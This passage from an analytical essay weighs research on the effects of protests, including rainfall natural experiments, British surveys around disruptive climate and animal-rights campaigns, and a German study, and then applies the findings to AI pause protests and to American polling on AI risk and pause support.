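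The researchers also compared the change in the vote between 2016 and 2020 in counties that had a protest with the change in similar counties that had none. By this measure, the protests raised the Democratic share by 1.2 to 1.8 points, according to PsyPost's *Black Lives Matter protests sparked a short term conservative backlash*. This method avoids the problem with rain but not the original one, that protests may have happened in places that were moving towards the Democrats anyway. Using a Gallup survey that ran daily from March to August 2020, the researchers also found a conservative reaction at first, so a survey that stopped after a few weeks could have led to the opposite conclusion.

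The researchers attribute the Democratic gain to changed views on racial inequality rather than higher turnout. The rainfall evidence provides little support for this. Dickens lists the estimated effects of rain on answers to two survey questions about race, and both are smaller than their standard errors.

The evidence of harm comes from riots. Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, used rainfall in April 1968, when riots followed the assassination of Martin Luther King, to estimate how violent protest affected that year's presidential election. He found that it lowered the Democratic share among white voters by about 5.6 points, with a margin of error of nearly five points either way. In the laboratory experiments, by contrast, reports of violence mostly failed to win support rather than reducing it. Wasow also found that white voters moved towards the Democrats near nonviolent protests, but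 he had no chance event like rain to isolate the effect, so those protests may have happened where voters were already moving that way.

He thinks this happened because news coverage shifted its focus to order, as Shuman and colleagues describe, and that news about police attacking peaceful marchers makes readers think about rights instead. The riots involved burning and looting, so the study is a poor guide to the effect of a dozen people sitting down outside OpenAI.

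The table gives the main estimates as Dickens reports them. He rescaled the Women's March and Earth Day figures to be roughly comparable with a difference between rainy and dry places.

| Protest | Outcome | Effect in points (standard error) | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Republican vote share | +1.55 (0.69) | Slightly overstated certainty |
| Women's March, 2017 | Vote share of women candidates | +2.48 (0.64) | Rain alone did not predict attendance |
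| Earth Day, 1970 | Support for the environment | +0.90 (0.53) | Clear only among the young |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic vote share | +2.7 (1.2) | Failed placebo test |
| Riots, 1968 | Democratic share among white voters | −5.56 (2.48) | Wide margin of error |

### Dickens's pooled estimate

Dickens combined the Tea Party, Women's March and Earth Day results and estimated that the protests raised vote share by 1.59 points on average, with a standard error of 0.48. If all three studies are sound, chance is very unlikely to explain the result. But he had no election result for Earth Day and used poll responses on support for the environment instead, so the estimate mixes vote share with opinion. When he left out the Women's March because that study relied on more than rain, the estimate fell to 1.14 points.

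As with the laboratory experiments, studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished. Reviewers usually check for this by seeing whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, but that doesn't work here because these studies all cover most American counties and are about the same size. Dickens instead added three hypothetical unpublished studies, one to match each real study, with the same standard error and an effect of zero. This halved the estimate to 0.80 points, with a standard error of 0.41, which is barely distinguishable from zero. He calls the test deliberately conservative, since nobody knows whether any such studies exist, but it shows that three null results would be enough to weaken the case.

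His result for favourability, meaning support for the protesters' aims in surveys, is weak even without the invented studies. The average rise was 2.68 points, with a standard error of 2.32. It rests on only two studies, one showing a gain of nearly 6 points in strong support for the Tea Party and the other a gain of less than 1 point for Earth Day. The evidence that protests change elections is therefore better than the evidence that they change opinions, as one would expect if turnout explains most of the gain in votes.

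Including the 1968 riots also makes the result much less certain, as the average falls to 1.06 points with a standard error of 0.78. Dickens thinks it is fair to exclude violent protests because other kinds of research also find that they work less well than nonviolent ones. I agree, but the favourable result then applies only to movements that stay nonviolent.

He ended up about 90% confident that protests work in some circumstances, but less sure how widely that holds. His review is careful, but he admits that he had little experience combining studies and did not fix his methods in advance. Social Change Lab's *Protest Outcomes Literature Review*, which he set out to check, puts the typical shift in votes and opinion at 2 to 5%. The shifts in the natural experiments are closer to the bottom of that range, or below it.

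### Fourteen waves of protest with little effect

Social scientists tend to write about protests that became famous, which makes protest look more powerful than it usually is. In *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, Gethin and Pons (2024) tried to avoid this by studying every large, sudden wave of protest on a subject for which they had survey data. They found 14 such waves in a database of about 110,000 American protests and similar events from 2017 to 2022, including the Women's Marches, the 2019 climate strike, Black Lives Matter, and March for Our Lives, a campaign for gun control.

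They compared national opinion just before and just after each wave began, paying special attention to marches that organisers had planned months ahead, since no shocking event had set those off. They also compared how much opinion changed in counties with and without a protest. Other news can change national opinion at the same time as a protest, making the protest's effect hard to isolate. This is less likely to distort the county comparison, but that comparison misses any effect that spreads across the country through television.

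Tweets and Google searches on the subject jumped when each wave of protests began, then returned to normal within about two weeks. The share of Americans who named the issue among the country's most important problems also rose, for up to three or four months. But this rise almost disappeared when the researchers looked only at marches planned in advance, or compared counties. So the shocking events may have done more than the protests to make the issues salient.

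Policy views barely changed. One of the surveys had nearly 500,000 respondents, so Gethin and Pons could rule out local shifts of more than one point. Black Lives Matter was the exception. Liberal views on race rose by about 4 points nationally after Floyd's death, but the change was much smaller when Gethin and Pons compared counties, and it didn't hold in every version of the analysis. The video of the killing may have changed more minds than the marches. Size doesn't explain the exception, since the 2017 and 2018 Women's Marches and March for Our Lives all drew more people than the Black Lives Matter protests by their count, and none consistently changed opinions.

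*The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, a revised version of the same paper, adds election results and the conduct of politicians and reaches much the same conclusion. Black Lives Matter again stands out, with gains for the Democrats and more legislative activity on race. The researchers take this as a sign that protest does more when it breaks the rules, but one exceptional movement is weak evidence for that idea, and Stop AI would be unwise to rely on it. The researchers also found that protests generally don't provoke political backlash unless they turn violent, which should reassure anyone who worries that a lawful march will turn the public against the cause.

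These results conflict with Dickens's less than they seem to. Ruling out a shift of more than one point doesn't rule out his lower estimate of 0.80. For vote intentions, the county comparison could rule out only changes of more than three points, so it could easily have missed an effect the size of the Tea Party's. The Tea Party also turned its rallies into local groups that kept meeting until the election, while many recent movements formed quickly on social media and had no stable leadership. The Women's March study measured votes for women candidates, which can rise even if nobody's policy views change.

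I think Gethin and Pons are the better guide for someone deciding whether to organise a march. They chose protests by size rather than reputation, so their typical result is closer to what an organiser should expect. The Tea Party shows what a movement can achieve when it has a party ready to receive its voters and keeps its members active afterwards.

### What carries over to AI

All five natural experiments concern the United States. Most evidence from elsewhere is weaker. For example, the German study of climate protests followed opinion over time, and Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) reports that people were 1.2% more likely to express concern about the climate in the two weeks after a protest. The fund pays for climate activism, so it has an interest in that result.

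The protests were also much larger than AI marches, which draw hundreds of people. Even the smallest of the 14 waves drew tens of thousands or close to it. Individual Tea Party rallies were closer in size to an AI march, with an average attendance of 815 in counties that held one, but more than 500 took place on the same day, many in places where 815 people are a noticeable part of the population. The 300 or so people who marched in London in February 2026 were about 0.003% of the city's residents, roughly a fiftieth of the Tea Party's average share. The estimate of 12.6 votes per protester therefore can't reasonably be used to credit the London march with 3,800 votes.

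It isn't clear who would have received those votes, either. Tea Party supporters who decided to vote knew which party to choose, but PauseAI marchers usually have no candidate or major party that supports a pause. Mobilizing supporters is therefore less valuable to the AI movement now than it was to the Tea Party, at least in elections. Supporters could still help by writing to legislators, where a handful of people may have more influence. If a pause became an issue between two candidates in a close race, turnout would quickly become more valuable.

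Most of these protests were about subjects on which Americans already had opinions, such as taxes, race and women's rights, which may be why they changed so few minds. These studies don't show whether a protest about something less familiar, such as existential risk from AI, would more often win people over or put them off. Earth Day is somewhat encouraging, but it was a huge and mostly friendly event about pollution that people could see and smell.

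The Tea Party's growth is perhaps the most useful evidence here for a small group. Good weather at one rally led to more organisers and a bigger rally the following year, which supports Elmore's belief that protests lead to further protests. This doesn't mean every small protest will grow, because the Tea Party started with hundreds of thousands of people who already agreed with it, and Thane thinks the AI movement doesn't yet have that kind of support.

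Nobody could yet use rainfall to estimate the effect of AI protests on votes, because that would require marches in hundreds of places on the same day. The walkout called for 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterm elections, comes closest so far. Even if enough counties took part, a change in the vote could reflect anger about jobs or data centres as easily as fear of extinction, because the walkout's partners include nurses and climate campaigners.

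## Surveys taken before and after disruptive protest campaigns

Researchers can't use rainfall to measure the effect of a single campaign, but they can interview the public just before it starts and again after it ends. Social Change Lab did this for three disruptive campaigns in Britain, and Johannes Brehm and Henri Gruhl used a similar method to study climate protests in Germany.

### Same people or fresh samples

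Researchers can draw a new random sample for each survey or interview the same people again. With new samples, some of the change between surveys comes from chance differences in who was selected. If half the public supports a policy, two samples of 2,000 people can easily differ by two points even if nobody has changed their mind.

Surveying the same people twice removes most of that noise, because researchers can compare each person's answers over time. But some people don't answer the second time, and the first interview may influence those who do. Someone who has recently answered questions about Just Stop Oil will probably notice the group more when it appears on the news.

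With either method, other news in the same weeks can hide a real effect or create the appearance of one. In Vandeweerdt's experiment, articles about disruptive protest made readers slightly more supportive of environmental policies. But the same study reports that British attitudes became less favourable to the environment over the two years in which those articles appeared. Someone who had polled the public only at the start and end of that period might have blamed the protesters for the decline.

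| Campaign | Interviews | People |
|---|---|---|
| Just Stop Oil at oil depots, from 1 April 2022 | 29 March, 9 April and 19 April | New samples of 2,057, 2,030 and 2,160 |
| Just Stop Oil on the M25 motorway, 7–11 November 2022 | 4 November and 14–21 November | 1,741, of whom 1,415 answered again |
| Animal Rising at the Grand National, 15 April 2023 | Just before, just after and six months later | 1,356 in the main survey, 1,441 in a comparison of separate samples |

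### Oil depots in April 2022

Just Stop Oil spent much of April 2022 blockading refineries and oil depots. Extinction Rebellion was protesting too, so surveys taken before and after measure the combined effect of both campaigns. In *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss of public support*, Social Change Lab reports no measurable change in average support for Just Stop Oil's goals, such as ending new oil and gas licences, which went from 4.61 to 4.67 on a seven-point scale. The samples were large enough to rule out a fall of more than about 0.03 standard deviations, unless something else raised support at the same time.

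The protesters were unpopular. Only 18% of people supported the protests, and 56% opposed them. In Nylund's experiments, which Anthropocene Magazine described in 2025, people likewise disliked the activists but did not become less supportive of their cause.

The share of people willing to take part in some form of climate activism rose from 8.7% to 11.3%. This result is less certain, because it is no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. The rise came from milder activities, such as talking to friends or going to a lawful protest, and people were no more willing to take part in civil disobedience than before.

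A major United Nations scientific report on climate change and a major British energy strategy also came out during the survey period, on 4 and 6 April. The Lab argues that if this news had caused the rise, most of it should have appeared by the second survey on 9 April. Of the three activities that became more popular, only contacting a member of parliament showed most of its rise by then, and the Lab accepts that it can't separate the causes in that case.

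One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought a few days was too soon to look for a backlash. The researchers replied that a real backlash should have left some sign at the height of the disruption, but agreed that they would have missed a change that came weeks later.

### The M25 and Friends of the Earth

In November 2022, Just Stop Oil supporters climbed the gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and disrupted traffic for a week. This time the Lab wanted to know whether a radical group changes support for a moderate one, and chose Friends of the Earth, a large, long-established environmental charity, as the moderate group. The Lab published a report first, and Ostarek and colleagues followed with an article in Nature Sustainability in 2024.

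According to Social Change Lab, the share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. This rise alone is weak evidence about the protest's effect, because COP27, the annual United Nations climate summit, opened on 6 November and ran for almost two weeks. The Lab credits the summit with a rise in support for climate policies over the same period.

The better evidence is that people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose most between the two surveys also tended to move furthest towards Friends of the Earth. If news from the summit had caused this, the same people should have become more supportive of climate policies. They didn't, and if anything they became slightly less supportive, though that could be chance.

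The surveys are field evidence of a small positive radical flank effect. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale. Each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth, which gives an average gain of about 0.02. Support for Friends of the Earth rose by 0.06 in total. Even if the link between awareness and support is entirely causal, the protest accounts for roughly a third of that rise, or less than one percentage point in the share of the public that supports the group.

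People were also no more willing to sign a petition for Friends of the Earth, give it money or attend its events. Older evidence from the American civil rights movement is more encouraging. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), Herbert Haines, the sociologist who coined the term "radical flank effect", studied donations to the seven major civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970 and concluded that radical groups had brought moderate ones more money from white donors. Giving money is a stronger sign of support than answering a survey, but the whole movement was growing in those years, so some of the money might have come anyway.

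Readers of *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, the version of the report posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised several objections. One doubted that 92% of British adults had heard of Just Stop Oil. The researchers agreed that the figure was too high, since about 60% of respondents also claimed to have heard of an organisation they had made up. The reader also worried that people who like to seem well informed might like to say they support Friends of the Earth. The researchers answered that the survey had briefly described both groups, so respondents would have known which was more disruptive.

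That doesn't fully answer the objection. A better defence is that people who exaggerate equally in both surveys show no change and so can't create the result, though people who exaggerated more the second time still could. The Lab also acknowledges that asking about the two groups one after the other may have sharpened the contrast between them, as in the laboratory experiments on radical flanks.

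### How long the Grand National backlash lasted

On 15 April 2023, members of Animal Rising went onto the racetrack at the Grand National and delayed the start. The group got the publicity it wanted, with more than 400 articles in a single day and over 60 interviews, and its sign-ups and donations rose sharply. But Rogers, Özden and colleagues found that the more people had heard about the protest, the less they agreed that society has a "broken relationship with animals". They also became less inclined to change how society treats animals used for entertainment and food. This looks like a backlash against the cause as well as the group, and it followed a real protest rather than a hypothetical one.

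Six months later, hearing about the protest was no longer linked to thinking worse of its cause, Ostarek, Klein and colleagues (2025) report in *Short and Long-Term Effects of Disruptive Animal Rights Protest*. People were also no longer thinking about animal welfare more often than they had before the race, according to Faunalytics' *The Long-Term Impact Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest*.

We can't tell from these surveys exactly how long the damage lasted, because nobody interviewed the sample between the first weeks and the sixth month. It could have faded in two weeks or in five months. People may also have forgotten how much they had heard about the protest, which would weaken the link even if some of them were still annoyed.

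Judging by separate samples, attitudes towards animals improved overall during those six months. Social Change Lab warns in its summary, *Short and long-term effects of disruptive animal rights protest*, that other events could have caused the improvement. The published paper is less cautious and suggests that the early backlash "might be a necessary short-term setback" on the way to progress. The surveys don't show that it was necessary, because attitudes might have improved just as much, or more, without it.

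### Protests on the German evening news

The German study has a stronger design. Brehm and Gruhl used a long-running household survey whose interviews take place throughout the year on a schedule fixed well in advance, so it was close to chance whether someone was interviewed just before or just after a protest. They picked 17 dates between 2016 and 2020 on which climate protests made the main evening news, and compared 24,535 interviews from the two weeks on either side.

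*Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* reports that the share of people worried about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher after a protest. About 81% of Germans were already worried in 2015. If the other 19% were not, roughly one in sixteen of them changed their answer. The rise was 1.0 points after lawful climate strikes and 1.6 points after civil disobedience, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

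As a check, they repeated the analysis with made-up protest dates and found no effect. Of the nine other worries they looked at, such as pensions and immigration, only worry about crime clearly rose. They suggest that news of protesters breaking the law may have reminded people of crime, although one false positive in nine tests wouldn't be surprising. Concern about climate change was still higher five to six weeks after a protest, so the effect wasn't just a reaction to that evening's news.

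The civil disobedience mostly targeted coal mines and power plants, so it was more like blocking an AI company's door than blocking a motorway. But the survey measured only whether people were worried about climate change, so it can't show whether they came to support particular policies or what they thought of the protesters.

### People who moved in opposite directions

Average support can stay flat while support rises in one group and falls in another. After the M25 protests, the more people had heard about Just Stop Oil, the more they tended to support climate policies if they felt a strong connection to Friends of the Earth, and the less they tended to support them if they had never felt much connection to it. This pattern was clear when the Lab compared different people at the same time. When it compared changes in the same people, the pattern was similar but could have been due to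 chance.

An economist on the forum objected to calling the first of these an effect, because people who know a lot about climate groups differ from others in many ways. The researchers replied that they hadn't meant to claim causation, and had cut the explanation when they shortened the report. So the M25 evidence for polarisation is suggestive at best.

Rogers and colleagues found that the harm from the Grand National protest was limited to people who already had fairly unfavourable views about animals. People with very favourable views became more favourable, but there were far fewer of them, so the average fell. As a hypothetical example, suppose a protest raises support by 2 points on a 100-point scale among sympathetic people and lowers it by 2 points among everyone else. Average support rises by 0.8 points if 70% of the public is sympathetic, but falls by 0.8 points if only 30% is.

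Brehm and Gruhl found no such split in Germany. Concern rose by 3.0 points among people on the right and 1.7 among people on the left, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But they warn that their results may not hold in countries with more polarised media.

### Three years of Just Stop Oil

The surveys so far cover single campaigns, but *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) covers three years of protest. It combines opinion polls and press coverage from March 2022 to March 2025, when Just Stop Oil announced an end to its disruptive protests. Concern about climate change stayed high throughout. Only 16% of the public viewed the group favourably, compared with 33% of Labour voters and 4% of Conservatives.

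The results were less favourable for the group's demand, a ban on new oil and gas licences. In May 2023, more people supported a ban than opposed it. By July, more opposed it, but by February 2025 supporters were ahead again. Most of the change in opinion came from Conservative voters, while Labour and Liberal Democrat voters moved slightly towards a ban.

Berglund and colleagues think the Conservative government caused the shift by arguing that Britain needed its own energy after Russia invaded Ukraine. They doubt that Just Stop Oil was responsible, because hardly anyone knew what it wanted. In their own small survey, which was not nationally representative, only 17 of 250 people could describe its demand with reasonable accuracy, although 83% had heard of the group.

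That argument is incomplete, because a Conservative voter could react to the energy secretary calling Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" without knowing the demand. The protests may have helped the government by giving it an unpopular group to associate with the policy. Opinion polls can't separate this effect from that of the argument about Russian energy, so the protesters may bear some of the responsibility.

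The protests probably did draw attention to licences. Articles mentioning them rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 that August, after a similar rise in coverage of Just Stop Oil. But in the months when the group got the most coverage, that coverage focused on the group itself, and mentions of licences didn't rise to match. Reporters also quoted the activists about half as often in June 2023 as in April 2022. The demand appeared clearly in 19 of 27 Guardian articles in April 2022 and in 2 of 34 in June 2023.

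Labour banned new licences after it won power. Berglund and colleagues say nobody can know whether it would have done so without the protests. They also think the protests may have made it somewhat easier for the government to pass harsher laws against protest, which would also affect groups that had never blocked a road.

### Researchers close to the protesters

Social Change Lab is sympathetic to the movements it studies and works closely with some of them. It knew the dates of the M25 action in advance. Animal Rising gave the researchers internal data on its sign-ups and told them which attitudes it hoped to change. Researchers need advance notice to survey people before a protest, but this access also gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the protesters.

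The Lab has some good protections against bias. It published its data and analysis plan for the M25 study, and it prominently reported the Grand National backlash, a finding that was probably unwelcome to Animal Rising. Just Stop Oil publicised the April 2022 results on its own website, but even there Ben Kenward, a psychologist who helped with the research, said "we don't know for sure" what had caused the increase in willingness to act.

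The Climate Emergency Fund, which supports both disruptive protesters and the Lab, is less neutral. Its *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* says that support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4% to 53.7% around the M25 protests. In the Lab's report, those figures measure support for the charity's goals, and support for the charity itself rose by less. The review omits COP27 and the signs of polarisation. It also advises caution about laboratory studies that find a backlash, on the grounds that they don't reflect real life, but doesn't mention that the Grand National surveys found a backlash to a real protest.

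Berglund and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Just Stop Oil, call its unpopularity "media-manufactured". Hostile newspapers surely contributed. But in the British experiment that varied both tone and tactics, radical tactics reduced approval of the activists about three times as much as a hostile report did. Many people seem to dislike disruption even without hostile coverage.

Brehm and Gruhl's study is the most useful check on these findings because its interviews came from a general household survey that wasn't designed around protests. Its results are consistent with the Lab's finding that disruption needn't damage a cause, but it doesn't test the Lab's claim about radical flanks.

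### A cause without a Friends of the Earth

The M25 result is the hardest to apply to AI. Half the British public already supported Friends of the Earth before the M25 protest, so people who disliked Just Stop Oil had a moderate group they could support instead. Few people have heard of PauseAI, so most people annoyed by a blockade at OpenAI wouldn't know of it as a moderate alternative. The names "Stop AI" and "PauseAI" are also much easier to confuse than "Just Stop Oil" and "Friends of the Earth".

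It is also unclear whether polarisation would move more people towards the cause or away from it. One forum reader expected radical tactics to backfire on causes with little public support, such as animal rights, because more people start out unsympathetic. The Lab replied that most people have no view yet on such issues, and radical protest makes them form one. AI fits this description fairly well. Most people already want more caution about AI, which should help the protesters, but we can't infer from this how they will react when somebody blocks a door and talks about extinction. The German results are somewhat encouraging, because protests there raised concern most when fewer people were already worried.

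The finding that backlash fades may not apply to AI protests either. People angered by the Grand National protest already had opinions about animals and could return to them once the anger passed. Someone who first hears about extinction risk from AI through a blockade has no earlier opinion to return to. If the primacy effect is strong, the bad impression could last longer than it did in Britain, unless they forget the protest.

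When a survey finds no backlash against an AI protest, that is weak evidence that none occurred, because so few people hear about these protests. Suppose 2% of the public hears about a sit-in, and support for an AI pause falls by 10 points among them. National support would fall by 0.2 points, far too little for a survey of 2,000 people to detect. Just Stop Oil was famous enough that a national poll could detect large effects, but no AI protest group has been nearly as famous.

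Even a backlash that fades can do damage if it comes at the wrong time. For example, a sit-in the week before a vote on an AI bill could reduce support for the bill until after the vote.

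## Experiments and polls on how AI risk is framed

A protest can easily give people who have no opinion about AI yet a bad first impression of AI risk. In the United States, at least, there are fewer and fewer such people. By the autumn of 2026 most Americans were worried about AI, so many who see a march outside an AI company will already share some of the marchers' concern.

### What Americans think of AI

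Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys that asked about AI in different ways. He left out polls of online panels that anyone can join, because their results can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew Research Center asked the same question of a randomly recruited panel and got 3%.

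All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. In 2021, when Pew worded the question slightly differently, 37% were more concerned than excited. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) also reports that 71% expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024.

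Many people also say they worry that AI could cause human extinction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in September that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), a Politico survey that month found that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one.

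Newspapers added these up and reported that 73% or 63% of Americans fear extinction. But people can say that an event "could potentially" happen, or be somewhat concerned about it, while thinking it unlikely. The more useful figures are the 38% who are very concerned and the 37% who see at least a significant risk. Even these may overstate what people believe. If 17% of Americans expected AI to destroy humanity, the marches would probably draw more than a few hundred people. Some of that 17% may have picked the strongest answer to show how much they dislike AI.

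In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. Existential risk from AI can come from either, but PauseAI and Stop AI mostly talk about systems that escape human control.

Concern is now somewhat higher among Democrats than Republicans. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll, published in October, in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. The gap was smaller in the Politico survey, where 72% on the left and 61% on the right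 saw at least a moderate risk to humanity.

In 2023, Elmore feared that Trump would demand a pause and his opponents would then defend rapid development. Instead, Trump has opposed slowing down, and his own party worries less than the other. His position seems a likelier cause of this gap in concern than a few small marches.

### Wide concern and low priority

None of this shows how important AI is to people compared with other issues. In the Associated Press poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But about as many said the same about protecting workers, and people can call any number of things very important. To measure salience, a pollster has to ask people to choose between issues.

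*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States and Britain. Respondents ranked AI as a concern below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. AI has been in the news far more since then, and by October 2026 data centres had become a prominent subject in several major American election races, so AI may rank higher now.

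Most people already agree that AI needs more caution, but they vote on other issues. If AI still ranks low among voters' priorities, a protest has more to gain by making people care more about AI risk than by persuading more of them to agree.

### How question wording inflates support for a pause

Support for a pause ranges from 30% to more than two-thirds, depending on the question. Some of the highest figures come from groups that want restrictions. Future of Life Institute (2025), whose open letter made the idea of a pause famous, asked Americans about an immediate pause until developers prove AI safe. Common Dreams reports a poll in which the firm Data for Progress described a bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules. Fox News' *Voters say go slow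 on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll that asked voters to choose between care and speed, without offering a pause as an option.

| Poll | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Politico, September 2026, in The Blaze | Pause or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
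| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Whether to support an immediate pause until AI is proven safe | Just under two-thirds support it |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | Whether to support the bill | More than two-thirds support it |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | 80% careful |

Much of the difference comes from the other answers each poll offered. Quinnipiac let people choose a slowdown, and 47% did. Politico offered only two choices. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* paraphrases them as saying that AI is already good enough and developers should pause to reduce the risks, or that developers should continue because the benefits are significant. Someone who wanted a slowdown had to pick one of these or say they didn't know. The two results are consistent if about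 18 of the 47 percentage points who chose a slowdown in Quinnipiac's poll would choose a pause when a slowdown isn't offered.

The wording of a question can also give people reasons to agree. The phrase "until safety is proven" implies that nobody has proven it yet. When a question describes a bill with a regulator and clear rules, people may agree because they like the regulator and the rules, and the pollster counts them as supporters of the pause. People also tend to agree with statements an interviewer reads to them, which raises support in any poll that asks about a single proposal.

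Support for a policy depends on the alternatives offered, even when every option is a restriction. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, gave voters different sets of policies to choose from. Voters picked mandatory safety and security standards whenever these were on the list. A pause looks popular when the alternative is doing nothing, but it might lose to safety standards.

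General support for caution is much more robust. Fox's question gave competition with China as a reason to go fast, and four-fifths of respondents still chose being careful. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few Americans want to stop AI completely, partly because they think the country has to compete and partly because they hope for medical discoveries.

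Overall, polls suggest that about three in ten Americans prefer a pause to a slowdown, and that nearly half would accept a pause if the only alternative were to carry on. Politico found similar support elsewhere, from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain. Campaigners who tell legislators that two-thirds of voters want a pause are using a figure from the top of the polling range.

A poll's wording also affects how well it measures a protest's success. Suppose a march persuades some people who wanted a slowdown to demand a pause instead. A poll with only two options would miss part of that change, because many of those people had already chosen the pause when a slowdown wasn't offered.

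### Which messages people find compelling

Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies who is likely to act on AI risk and what to tell them. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take the risk of extinction seriously, and say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. But their earlier survey had pointed to jobs and relationships as the best themes, so they had a view before they ran the test.

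In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. A message scores well if people often pick it as the most compelling and rarely as the least.

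Of the six messages, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk was last or second to last in most groups. The exception was people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth. The result is a fairly clear ranking of messages, but much weaker evidence of what would mobilise people.

The paper introduces the test as a way to find which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but nobody in the test did either. The test also had no control group that saw no message, so the scores can't show whether any message would increase action. Suppose 10 in 100 people would sign a petition without reading anything, 25 would sign after a message about extinction, and 30 would sign after one about jobs. The extinction message would more than double signatures and still lose to the jobs message nearly every time people compared the two.

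Three messages are also too few to judge a theme by. A single line, about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made someone doubt what was real, sharply lowered the average for mental health. Without that line, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning people picked its messages as best about as often as worst. One or two badly written sentences could have lowered the score for existential risk in the same way.

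The researchers' own focus groups cast doubt on their advice about jobs. Participants cared a lot about employment but rarely connected the risk to their own jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A compelling message about jobs can therefore lead people to seek training rather than protest.

The paper offers three psychological explanations for the poor result for extinction: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The test didn't examine any of these. The explanation about death fits the results poorly, because the messages about weapons of mass destruction also concerned mass death and did better. Campaigners against nuclear weapons mobilised huge numbers of people with a message about annihilation. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that those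 people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If they are right, the main obstacle is that nobody has yet seen an AI catastrophe, and a serious accident could change how people respond to the same words.

Their evidence from Google searches is more persuasive on the value of stories about children. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the open letter of 2023 and the experts' statement on extinction, then rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. People made these searches without a researcher asking them to, though searching isn't campaigning either.

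### Political messages and petitions

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger experiment, with a control group and a real petition that participants could sign. The researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024, after publishing their plan. The paper has not yet been peer-reviewed.

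Participants read one of three statements by an invented politician, or none. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs, and policies to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, the politician warned of job losses and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy. Participants had to answer questions about the text correctly before continuing. They then said whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org.

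| Statement | Wanting politicians to intervene (64% without a statement) | Willing to sign any petition (45% without a statement) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No clear change |

The results are less discouraging for protesters than the paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, suggests. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign. The pessimistic statement, which is the closest to what a protester would say, had no significant effect on signing and raised demand for intervention the most.

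This is still a warning for organisers, because demand for action rose by nearly seven points without any visible rise in the number of people willing to do something about it. About 43% of the whole sample said they intended to sign, but only about 3% signed on the website. Some of that drop is probably due to the survey's design, since the link appeared only at the end. A protest that shifts opinion by a few points may therefore produce hardly any letters or volunteers unless it gives people something easy to do as soon as they agree with it.

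The result for the balanced statement might matter for news coverage. A television report on a march often includes the company's answer, which may leave viewers thinking that the matter is uncertain. If they react as the participants did, they will want politicians to act but be slightly less willing to sign anything themselves. The fall in willingness came from people who had no clear view beforehand, the group a protest most needs to reach. The comparison is loose, though, because participants heard one politician promise two kinds of policy, not two sides arguing.

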